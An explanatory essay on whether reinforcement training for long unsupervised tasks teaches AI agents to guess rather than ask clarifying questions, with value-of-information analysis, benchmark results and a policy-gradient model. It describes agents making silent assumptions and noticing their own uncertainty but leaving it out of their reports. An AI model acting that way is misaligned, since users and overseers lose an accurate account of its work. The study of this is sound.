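# Whether training AI agents for long unsupervised tasks makes them guess instead of ask, and how asking can be measured

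## What agents do when instructions leave something out

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system or a web browser, to carry out a task through a series of actions. People instruct agents much as they would a colleague, and their instructions usually leave something out. Suppose that on 10 February a manager tells an agent to "write the quarterly report on sales." The company's fiscal year ends on 30 April, so its last complete fiscal quarter ran from November to January, while the last complete calendar quarter ran from October to December. The two quarters share two months, and a report on either would look right at a glance, but the totals would differ.

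The manager's request is underspecified, meaning it lacks information the agent needs to do what the user wants. The agent can respond in four ways.

The agent can look for the answer. Earlier reports may be in the same folder, and if they all use the fiscal calendar, the agent can do the same without asking anyone. Looking takes a few extra steps, and it fails when the folder is empty or when half of the old reports use one calendar and half use the other.

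An agent can ask the user a clarifying question to get missing information or find out which reading of a request they meant. For example, it could ask the manager, "Do you mean November to January, or October to December?" The manager's answer will probably be right, but they may be in a meeting until four, and the work can't continue until then.

The agent can also make an assumption and state it. For example, it picks the fiscal quarter and writes at the top of the report that the figures cover November to January. A manager who wanted a different quarter sees the mistake in seconds, but how long the correction takes depends on how the agent built the report. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on building financial spreadsheets from scratch, and one of its criteria calls for a single, clearly labelled date that sets every period in the workbook. The manager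 can then change the quarter by editing one cell instead of hunting through the sheets. If only two quarters are possible, the agent could also deliver both versions, though this would not work for twenty.

The agent can also make a silent assumption, which means it fills the gap with its own guess and doesn't tell the user. It picks a quarter, titles the page "Quarterly report" and delivers it. The guess is as likely to be right as it would be with a note at the top, but the manager has no reason to check it and may forward the report to the board.

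### Several readings, or a missing fact

The word "quarterly" has two sensible meanings here, and each leads to a complete and accurate report. Financial terms are often ambiguous in this way. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Meta's operating income. Meta's filing supports two figures for 2023: $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. The paper lists the difference between fiscal and calendar years as another standard source of confusion.

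Now suppose the manager had added, "and convert the foreign sales at the rate we agreed." If no file records the rate, the agent is missing a fact it can't work out by reasoning, rather than choosing between possible readings. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, makes the same distinction. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for instructions with several readings and "underspecification" only for missing information, whereas the term as used above covers both.

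Missing information and ambiguous wording can be hard to tell apart. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a database question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing that never defines "quick". This could be seen as a missing number or as a phrase with many possible meanings. In practice, the two kinds of gap differ in how likely a guess is to be right. An agent that picks between two calendars at random will be right half the time, while an agent that invents an exchange rate will almost never be right. Trinh and colleagues also deliberately include contradictory instructions in their tasks, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California. An agent that guesses in such a case overrules one of the user's own statements.

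### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent under-asks when it fails to ask a question whose answer is worth the interruption, and over-asks when it asks one whose answer is not. The same question can be worth asking in one situation and not in another. If the folder holds eight earlier reports that all use the fiscal calendar, asking the manager which quarter to use is over-asking. If the folder is empty and the report is going to the auditors, failing to ask is under-asking.

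Over-asking causes problems even though a needless question does not put a wrong number in front of anyone. Pu and colleagues note that the user has to break off other work, the task stalls until a reply comes, and a user who gets too many questions stops trusting the agent. Trinh and colleagues remark that an agent with fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that a question at the very start may concern something the agent would have found in the files two steps later. A late question may come after the agent has done something it cannot undo. The models in that study ranged from over-asking in 52% of sessions to never asking.

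Researchers measure the two failures with precision and recall, which they borrow from the study of search engines. Suppose a tester deliberately removes four facts from the manager's request, and the agent asks five questions. Two of the questions each recover a missing fact, and the other three are about things the request already made clear. Precision is the share of questions that recover a missing fact, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Recall is the share of missing facts that the agent recovers, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest is under-asking, and it scores 100% on precision and 25% on recall. Trinh and colleagues give a hypothetical example of over-asking, in which an agent needs fifty questions to recover four of five missing facts, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%.

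While these measures describe the questions, many studies of agents measure the finished work with pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. If an agent tries ten tasks three times each and succeeds at least once on six of them, its pass@3 is 60%, even if only 6 of its 30 attempts (20%) succeeded. An agent that guesses can therefore score well. If it picks between the two calendars at random and does everything else perfectly, it has a 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, chance of getting the right quarter at least once in three attempts, but only a 50% chance of getting it right in the single report the manager receives.

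### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers build an agent's underlying model in stages, and each stage could affect what the model does when instructions leave something out. Companies order and mix the stages differently, but the general outline is common.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model contains a good deal of information about fiscal years, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Given the line "Write the quarterly report on sales", it may respond with another task, as if the line were part of a to-do list.

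In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example responses so that it answers an instruction instead of continuing the text. The model learns the manner of the examples as well as their content. If nearly all of them answer immediately, the model has few clarifying questions to imitate.

Developers then train the model on human preferences. People choose the better of two responses to the same instruction, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people choose. Usually a second model learns to predict these choices so that it can score far more responses than people could read. The people choosing often see only the responses, before anyone has relied on them. Someone comparing two quarterly reports may not know which quarter the manager meant.

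Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training stage that matters most for long tasks. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check rewards the attempts that pass, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the check is typically a set of software tests. For the quarterly report, it might compare the total in the last row with a stored figure. The research group Epoch AI notes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a program can easily verify whether an answer is correct.

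An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished task passes a check. Suppose a task asks for a quarterly total without saying which of two calendars defines the quarter, and the check compares the answer with a total that someone stored in advance using one of them. Unless the developer adds a person or a program to answer questions, the model can only pick a quarter and see whether the attempt passes. The argument that such training teaches guessing starts from this limitation.

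Developers turn a trained model into an agent by placing it inside a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. The model opens a folder, receives the list of files, opens one of them, and so on until it outputs a message that the task is finished. It can ask the user a question partway through only if the program provides a way to do so.

### What counts as a long task

A long-horizon task takes dozens to hundreds of successive actions, with little or no human involvement. The user may be reachable, but contacting them has drawbacks.

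The usual measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length, in human time, at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts that length at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

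These numbers measure how hard a task is, in hours of human work, not how long an agent runs unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The numbers also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported lengths 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, partly to make them fair to the people and agents who attempt them. Poeltl and colleagues also repeatedly revised the instructions for their spreadsheet tasks to remove any ambiguity they found. The longest of these tasks would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. Clear instructions make sense for measuring skill, but they mean that a model can achieve an impressive task length without being tested on instructions that omit a necessary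 detail, such as which quarter to cover.

A gap in the instructions also matters more when the task is long. If the agent settles on October to December in its second step, every later table and chart depends on that choice. Small mistakes can carry forward in the same way. One of the spreadsheet tasks from Poeltl and colleagues requires a model of a company's finances for each day over ten years, and if the agent forgets to deduct a $100 expense from cash, every later day is wrong.

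### Misjudging and not asking

The complaint that training makes agents guess could mean that training makes them worse at judging what users want, or that it leaves their judgement unchanged but makes them less willing to ask when they are unsure.

Two agents might both deliver the October-to-December report when the manager wanted November to January. The first never considered the fiscal calendar. The second wrote in its working notes that "quarterly" might mean fiscal quarters, but chose the calendar quarter anyway and left the doubt out of the report. The manager cannot tell from the reports which agent noticed the ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues examined thousands of records of failed attempts and found both patterns. In some, the model held wrong beliefs with confidence and showed no sign of having noticed a gap. In others, the error persisted even though the model had noticed its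 own uncertainty.

The two agents need different remedies. An instruction to ask whenever in doubt may well be enough for the second agent, but it won't help the first, which has no doubt to act on. It might even make matters worse by prompting questions about details such as the font. The first agent's problem also occurs when a request has no gaps. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of how well agents fetch financial figures, includes a question about Smith & Wesson Brands, whose fiscal year also ends in April. The question left nothing out and specified the fiscal fourth quarter of 2015, but a common error was to look up the calendar fourth quarter.

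If a model asks fewer questions after a round of training, it may have become reluctant to ask, or it may equally have become better at finding old reports in folders and reading what people mean, and so have less to ask about. Counting questions is not enough to tell which happened. One also has to know, for each question the model did not ask, whether it needed the answer.

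## When a question is worth its cost

An agent needs an answer only if the answer could improve what it does next. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is the difference between the result the agent expects with the answer and the result it expects from its best guess. The agent should ask when that value is greater than the loss caused by the interruption.

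Suppose the right quarterly report is worth 100 to the manager and the wrong one 20, because a few of its charts are still usable. Based on old emails, the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that "quarterly" means the fiscal quarter. If it guesses, it will write the fiscal version, with an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If it asks and the manager replies, it will write the right version, worth 100, so the answer is worth 24. The agent should ask only if the interruption costs less than that.

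A quicker way to get 24 is to multiply the chance that the guess is wrong (0.3) by what a wrong guess loses (80). Whether to ask therefore depends on how much a wrong guess would lose as well as how unsure the agent is. If the manager only wants a rough picture and the wrong report is worth 90, the answer is worth 3 and the agent should proceed without asking. If the report is going to the auditors and a wrong one would do enough damage to be worth −500, the answer is worth 30 even to an agent that is 95% sure.

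Asking should be compared with the best thing the agent can do without asking, which is seldom to make a silent assumption. Suppose the agent states its assumption in a note at the top of the report, so that the manager can spot a wrong quarter and send the report back. If this makes the wrong report worth 60 instead of 20, guessing yields 88 and the answer is worth only 12. An agent has less reason to ask when it can make its mistakes easy to find and fix.

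The value of a question also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the manager misremembers one time in ten which quarter the board wants, following the reply yields 92 on average, and the question is worth 16. If the manager is right only 70% of the time, the reply is no more reliable than the old emails, and the question is worth nothing.

### When the agent misjudges its own certainty

Suppose asking reduces the payoff by 10. Asking then yields 90 and guessing yields 76 on average, so the agent should ask. But an overconfident agent might put the probability that the fiscal quarter is intended at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7. It expects 96 from guessing, so it thinks the answer would add only 4, less than the 10 it would lose by asking, and it guesses. On average, it gets 14 less than it would have by asking.

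This agent applied the rule correctly to a wrong probability. A developer could get it to ask by telling it that interruptions do almost no harm, but it would then also ask when the probability really is 0.95, for a net loss of 6 each time. An underconfident agent asks when it should guess. If it puts the probability at 0.5, it values the answer at 40 and will ask even though the interruption takes away 30, which leaves the manager with 70 instead of 76. Asking well therefore depends a good deal on accurately estimating what the user probably meant.

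### Where the rule comes from

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966). He imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that would go to the lowest bidder, and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. The company should pay no more than the amount by which knowing that bid before setting its own would raise its expected profit.

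Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson and also finds it in unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey. Hosiasson proved that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, and very often makes them better off. For example, if checking the forecast takes no time, checking it before leaving the house can't hurt on average. The result assumes that the decision-maker updates their beliefs properly and then picks the option with the highest expected value. Pettigrew notes that the result can fail under other theories of choice, such as those that give extra weight to risk.

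Risk also complicates subtracting a question's cost from its value. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two standard measures of what information is worth: how much it raises expected utility, and the most one should pay for it. In the paper's example, a cautious company has two departments. One can accept or decline an even bet to win or lose $1,000. The other can take a sure $1,000 or accept a bet with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For a range of moderate levels of risk aversion, learning how its bet will turn out is worth more to the first department by the utility measure, but more to the second by the price measure. The two measures are guaranteed to agree across separate decisions only for someone indifferent to risk. An agent that rations one person's attention across several tasks has to make the same kind of comparison,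 and the paper's results support comparing by price. The report example avoids the problem by treating the manager as indifferent to risk.

Horvitz applied the rule to office software in LookOut, a program that spotted emails about meetings and offered to put them in the user's calendar (*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, 1999). LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead. A classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value at that probability.

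Suppose LookOut scores 1 for opening the calendar when the user wants it open or leaving it closed when the user doesn't, 0 for either mistake, and 0.8 for asking in both cases. It should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar open is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and open it above 80%. In the quarterly report example, if the penalty for asking is 10, the agent should ask when its probability for the fiscal quarter is between 12.5% and 87.5%, and otherwise write the likelier version.

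Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with circumstances. An unwanted action bothers people more when they are concentrating on other work, so LookOut should need a higher probability before acting then. He measured how long users spent on a message before they opened the calendar, found that they took longer with longer messages, and had the program wait longer before making offers on those messages.

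LookOut had only one thing to ask about, but Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used the same theory to choose among questions. They collected 77,097 posts from technical help forums, each with a reader's clarifying question and the answer it received. In one of their examples, a poster needs help configuring a computer that runs the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the poster can answer it and the answer will probably help. The poster could also easily give the make of their wifi card, but that answer would probably be useless. Asking whether they have a specific combination of version, kernel and processor type is too narrow, because a "no" rules out very little.

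To score a question, Rao and Daumé take every answer it might receive, multiply the probability of the answer by how useful the post would be with that answer added, and sum the results:

value of question q = Σ P(answer | post, q) × U(post + answer)

The system finds the ten most similar posts in the collection and uses the questions people asked there as candidates. It estimates the probabilities and the usefulness with neural networks. The formula has no penalty for asking, so it can be used to rank questions but not to decide when an agent should ask none. Usefulness here means how complete the post becomes, not whether anyone then solves the problem.

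The researchers also hired ten experts to judge 500 posts. Pairs of experts rarely agreed on the best question (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.15, where 1 is perfect). But one expert's best question was usually acceptable to the other, with agreement of 0.87. A test that accepts only one correct question would therefore penalise many good ones.

### Applying the rule to language models

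In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do the whole calculation. The model first lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then drafts several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each possibility, and re-estimates the probabilities for every predicted answer. These estimates give the expected result with and without each answer. The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting the cost of asking, repeats the process, and acts once no question is worth asking.

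The usual alternative is to set a confidence threshold, such as asking whenever the model is less than 90% sure. A fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. If an agent is 90% sure, an answer that removes all doubt raises its expected score by 0.1 points in the animal game and 1 point in the medical one. If asking deducts half a point, the agent should guess the animal but ask about the illness, and no single threshold would lead it to do both.

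The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, flight selection and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. In the mixed guessing game with a very low question cost, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. This comparison is demanding because the researchers could tune each threshold to the task, while the new method needed no tuning.

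Two weaknesses remain. The method relies on the probabilities the model states, so an agent that states 0.95 when it should state 0.7 will still skip the question. The method also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the manager's request leaves out both the quarter and the region, each with two equally likely readings, and the report is worth 100 if both are right and 20 otherwise. Guessing both yields 40 on average. Getting one answer raises the average to 60, but if each question costs 25, that gain of 20 is too small and the agent won't ask. Asking both questions would yield 100 − 50 = 50, which is 10 more than guessing.

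### What an interruption costs

The examples so far treat the cost of a question as a single number. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) splits this cost into parts for an agent that works on several tasks with limited human attention. Each period in which a task stays unfinished adds a cost, which is higher for urgent tasks. Each search the agent makes, each question it submits and each answer the person gives also adds a cost. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

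Suppose it is one o'clock and the manager is in meetings until four. If the delay costs 5 an hour, the notification 1 and the manager's reply 2, the question costs 18, so the agent should ask if the answer is worth 24. If the report is urgent and the delay costs 8 an hour, the question costs 27 and the agent should guess. The notification and the reply are counted separately, so an agent that sends its question at one, finds the old reports at two and withdraws the question incurs the cost of the notification but not of the reply. The delay also costs less if the agent can lay out charts while it waits.

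These values are assumptions of the model, and they are hard to measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which gives agents a budget of interruptions, had two paid annotators compare pairs of conversations and rate how burdensome each was. The users in the conversations were simulated, so the ratings reflect how tiresome the questions look to a reader, rather than to someone who had to stop work to answer them. A budget avoids the need to put an exact value on that burden. If an agent may ask three questions in a day, asking one means giving up the best other question it could have asked.

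### How the value changes during a task

An agent can also look for the answer before asking. Suppose asking lowers the task's value from 100 to 90, while opening the folder of old reports lowers it by 2 and has an even chance of settling which calendar the company uses. Looking first, and asking only if the folder doesn't help, yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 − 2, or 93 on average, compared with 90 for asking at once. With these numbers, looking first is better whenever the folder has more than a one-in-five chance of settling the matter.

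Waiting becomes expensive if the agent builds on its guess in the meantime. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a May 2026 study from the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, expresses this as a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of the answer at the start, and VOI(t) is its value after t actions. C(t) is the share of work already committed, meaning work that depends on the missing information. An answer worth 24 at the start is worth at most 12 once half the work is committed. If the question costs 10, it is no longer worth asking once C(t) passes about 58%.

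The paper defines C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far. If an agent has taken one action so far, and that action depends on the missing fact, the agent counts as fully committed and the answer is worthless under the bound, even though the agent has lost only one step. The bound makes more sense if C is a share of the work in the whole task. It also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, but fixing a well-built spreadsheet may only require changing one cell.

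The researchers expected the value of supplying missing information to fall at different speeds for different kinds of information. A missing goal, such as what to deliver or in what format, affects nearly every step, so the value of supplying it should fall quickly. A missing input, such as which database holds the customer records, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it on its own. They expected a missing constraint, such as a rule that all figures must be in thousands, to cause damage when the agent learns of it late and it conflicts with finished work. They also tested missing context, meaning background knowledge of the field, which they expected to behave like a missing goal.

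### What happens when answers arrive late

To measure these effects, the researchers supplied the missing information at set points and did not let the agents ask questions. They used 84 tasks from three collections, after Pu and colleagues had removed details from the tasks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. In one condition the agent had the full instructions from the start, and in another it never received the missing detail. In five more, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a run of typical length.

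With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs. The models, which are no longer current, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

The table gives pass@3 for each collection and kind of gap. It leaves out context gaps, which few tasks tested, and constraint gaps on MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany, where even full instructions made no difference.

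| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
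| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

On MCP-Atlas the goal results fit the prediction well. An answer at 10% of the run was almost as good as full instructions, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. In one task, the user asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis" and meant CSV, a plain-text table format. Without that detail, the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the answer came halfway through the run, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

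Input information on MCP-Atlas lost its value more slowly, but it was less valuable to begin with. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look through them, so an answer mainly saves it the search.

The steep early drop for goals appeared only on MCP-Atlas, where a typical run takes 6 to 20 actions. On TheAgentCompany, goal information made no clear difference at any point, probably because the agents failed most of those tasks even with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal supplied at 90% of the run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, more than half of the improvement that full instructions brought. Perhaps an agent that learns late what a repair should do can often revise its code, as programmers do.

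The study's samples are small. The goal results on MCP-Atlas rest on 18 pairs of a task and a model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means that 9 pairs succeeded instead of 14. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from 12 to 31 pairs per kind of gap, and some of them can only be noise, since agents that lacked context did better (0.75) than agents with full instructions (0.67). The counts are also too high. TheAgentCompany's add up to 130 pairs, although 30 tasks run on three models give only 90, and SWE-Bench Pro's add up to 88, although 18 tasks give only 54. The study apparently counts tasks with two gaps under both headings, despite a note that each pair counts once.

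An answer made a statistically significant difference only if it supplied a goal or constraint without which the task fails outright, and only if it came no later than 30% of the way through the run.

Pass@3 may also understate what an answer is worth to a user, because it gives an agent three chances to guess right. The researchers reduced this effect by turning off the randomness in the models' outputs, which makes an agent more likely to repeat the same guess.

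### Is a late answer worse than none?

According to the abstract, supplying any kind of information past the midpoint makes performance worse than never asking. The paper's results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received constraint information at 90% of the run scored 0.68, against 0.56 for agents that never received it. The full results, including the rows omitted above, allow 22 comparisons between an answer at 70% or 90% of the run and no answer. Agents did better with the late answer in 12 of them, equally well in 4 and worse in 6. They did better with it in all eight comparisons on SWE-Bench Pro.

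Of the six that went the other way, three differ by 0.01 and one rests on five pairs. The most substantial is input information on MCP-Atlas at 90% of the run (0.25 against 0.33), a gap of about two pairs out of 28. The abstract presents the findings as challenging the idea that earlier is always better, but the results discussion concludes that "earlier is always better" and that there is no sharp cutoff. Apart from some noise, the evidence fits the discussion's conclusion better.

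Hosiasson's result also gives a reason to doubt that late answers are harmful in themselves. These answers were free, and an ideal agent that learned something too late to use could carry on as before. If late answers do lower success, the agent must be handling them badly. The researchers describe an agent that learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, tried to rescale what it had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors. If the agent handled late corrections better, it would avoid that loss without changing when it asks.

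Agents waste more work when answers arrive later. One measure of this waste is the share of actions before the answer that a fully informed agent would not have taken. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because some of the extra actions, such as listing the tables in a database, gave the agent useful information.

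The researchers also argue that the best time for an answer depends mostly on the task, because the tasks ranked in a similar order across models. On TheAgentCompany, the rank correlations between models were 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 means identical order. But tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another regardless of when the answer arrives, so shared difficulty could explain much of this agreement. Across all three collections, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.67.

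### When agents choose the moment themselves

The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user for information at any time. Three models each did 100 sessions on seven office tasks from TheAgentCompany, all missing some information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude 50%.

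The number of questions GPT-5.2 asked per session is better evidence that it over-asks than its 52% ask rate, which is the paper's reason for calling it an over-asker. Every task had a gap, although the agent could succeed at some tasks despite it, so asking in half of the sessions is not obviously too much. But GPT-5.2 asked 89 questions in 52 sessions, and the simulated user answered every question with all the missing information, so the 37 follow-up questions could bring nothing new. Claude never asked more than once in a session.

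Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The experiment gives little support for the researchers' hypothesis that the quality of questions may matter more than their number. The simulated user's reply didn't depend on the wording of the question, so a vague question got the same information as a precise one. Claude also asked nothing in 77 of its 100 sessions, so much of its advantage may have come from being better at the tasks.

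The abstract also states that no model asked at the best time. For questions about goals, the best time was the first tenth of the run, and both models that asked did so well after it. But office tasks like these contributed little to that estimate, since the timing of goal information made no clear difference in them. For questions about inputs, the paper itself places GPT-5.2's average timing within the useful period.

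The ask rates also depend on the instructions, which warned the agents that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for any missing details. Real users seldom add such a warning, so the same models might well ask less in ordinary use. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in 100 sessions, even though it had the warning and a user who would have told it everything.

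## Why rewarding finished tasks could teach models to guess

The argument that training teaches agents to guess rests on four claims about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: the training tasks include all the necessary information, nobody is available to answer questions, the automatic check accepts only one result, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as an informed choice. Developers' reports support some of these claims better than others.

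Developers work hard to remove gaps from the instructions in training tasks. Many coding tasks start as real changes to software projects, and the descriptions that people wrote for those changes are often vague. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing them, for one coding agent, with instructions generated from the finished code and the tests that will judge the agent's attempt, then removing any task whose instructions are still ambiguous or incomplete. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of such tasks, includes a task only if three language models all rate its instructions as adequate. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection used an agent as an "ambiguity judge" to find tasks that had several reasonable solutions but whose tests accepted only some of them. Where practical, the agent wrote one of the excluded solutions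 and ran it to show that the tests rejected it. Reflection discarded tasks that failed this review.

Stating everything the tests require in the instructions is sensible, because otherwise competent attempts fail for reasons the model can't learn from. But the model then practises on instructions written by someone who already knew the answer, which is not how a manager asks for a quarterly report.

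The tasks usually have no user either. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists the four parts of a coding task as a repository of code, an instruction, a sandbox where the tests can run, and a verifier that checks whether the agent succeeded. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer through its screen, requires every check to give 0 for the starting state and 1 for a finished example. An agent that asks a question and waits leaves everything in its starting state, so it scores 0. Reflection tested its command-line tasks with a script that does nothing, and required the script to score 0 in all five attempts.

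The claim that the check accepts only one result is less certain. KAT-Coder's developers count a solution as correct only if it passes every test, which leaves little room for a different reading of the task. Reflection, however, wanted its checks to accept a range of reasonable choices when the instructions leave a detail open, such as the file format. This is fairer to the model, but an agent can then pick any sensible format without asking and get the full reward every time, even though a real user might need a particular one.

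An outcome reward depends only on the finished work, so an agent that picks the right quarter at random gets the same reward as one that finds it in old reports. If the check compares only the totals, a note stating the assumption earns nothing extra. Trinh and colleagues make the same objection to coding benchmarks, which they say "reward confident autonomy".

The claims don't fit together perfectly. If a task is fully specified, the agent has nothing to guess, so training on it can't reward guessing and can only make questions useless. Training rewards guesses on tasks with missing details that the filters didn't catch. Such tasks do get through, since Reflection found ambiguous descriptions among its artificially generated tasks when it ran a first batch through its checks and into training.

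### How rewards change the preference for asking

To see how strong the pressure to guess is and what it depends on, suppose a model chooses once per task between asking and guessing. Each action has a number, called its preference, and the standard softmax formula turns the two preferences into probabilities. If the preferences are equal, the model asks half the time.

After each attempt, training raises the preference for the chosen action if the reward was above average and lowers it if the reward was below average. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the size of the change. The chosen action's preference moves by one minus its probability, times the amount by which the reward beat the average. Every other action's preference moves the opposite way, by its own probability times the same amount. (A small constant, the learning rate, scales both changes.)

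Let p be the probability of asking. The model asks in a share p of its attempts, and each one changes the preference for asking by (1 − p) × (reward for asking − average). It guesses in the remaining 1 − p, and each of those changes the preference for asking by −p × (reward for guessing − average). When the two are weighted by how often they happen and added, the average cancels out:

push on asking = p × (1 − p) × (reward for asking − reward for guessing)

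Now suppose the manager's company has offices in three countries, and the request doesn't say which of three equally likely currencies to use. The agent passes the check 90% of the time when it uses the right currency, so a guess earns 0.3 on average. Asking uses some of the agent's limited steps, which lowers the expected reward by 0.1, so it earns 0.8 on average if someone replies. If nobody replies, the attempt ends and earns 0.

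With equal probabilities, p × (1 − p) is 0.25, and the pushes are as follows.

| Task | Does anyone reply? | Asking earns | Not asking earns | Push on asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency missing | No | 0 | 0.3 | −0.075 |
| Currency missing | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.125 |
| Complete | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.025 |
| Complete | No | 0 | 0.9 | −0.225 |

When the currency is missing and nobody replies, training makes the agent ask less often, even though it guesses the wrong currency two times in three. When a user does reply, training makes it ask more often. The check and the chance of guessing correctly are the same in both cases.

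The most surprising result is in the last row, where filling in the missing currency triples the pressure against asking when nobody replies, because an agent that stops to ask gives up a 90% chance of success instead of a 30% chance. The careful cleaning that developers describe may therefore discourage questions more than the leftover gaps do.

These figures hold only if an unanswered question ends the attempt. If the program instead sent the agent a message to carry on, the agent would lose a few steps and then guess. It would earn 0.2 rather than 0.3, and the push would be only −0.025.

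The push also weakens as questions become rare. If the model asks 1% of the time, p × (1 − p) is about 0.01, and the push from a user who replies falls from 0.125 to about 0.005. Training also has to estimate these averages from a limited number of attempts. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), for example, uses groups of eight. A model that asks 1% of the time has less than an 8% chance of asking at least once in eight attempts, and if it never asks, training can't compare asking with guessing. A developer who adds a user after questions have become rare may therefore see little change for a while.

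### When training mixes different tasks

Real training mixes many kinds of task. Suppose every task has a user who replies, but only some tasks have a gap, and the model can't tell which. It must then use one probability of asking for all of them. If a share q of the tasks have a gap, the model learns to ask only if

q × 0.125 > (1 − q) × 0.025

This holds when q is greater than 1/6. If fewer than one task in six has a gap, training teaches the model to stop asking questions, even though asking more than doubles the success rate on the tasks that need it. The threshold doesn't depend on how often the model asks at the start, because p × (1 − p) multiplies both sides.

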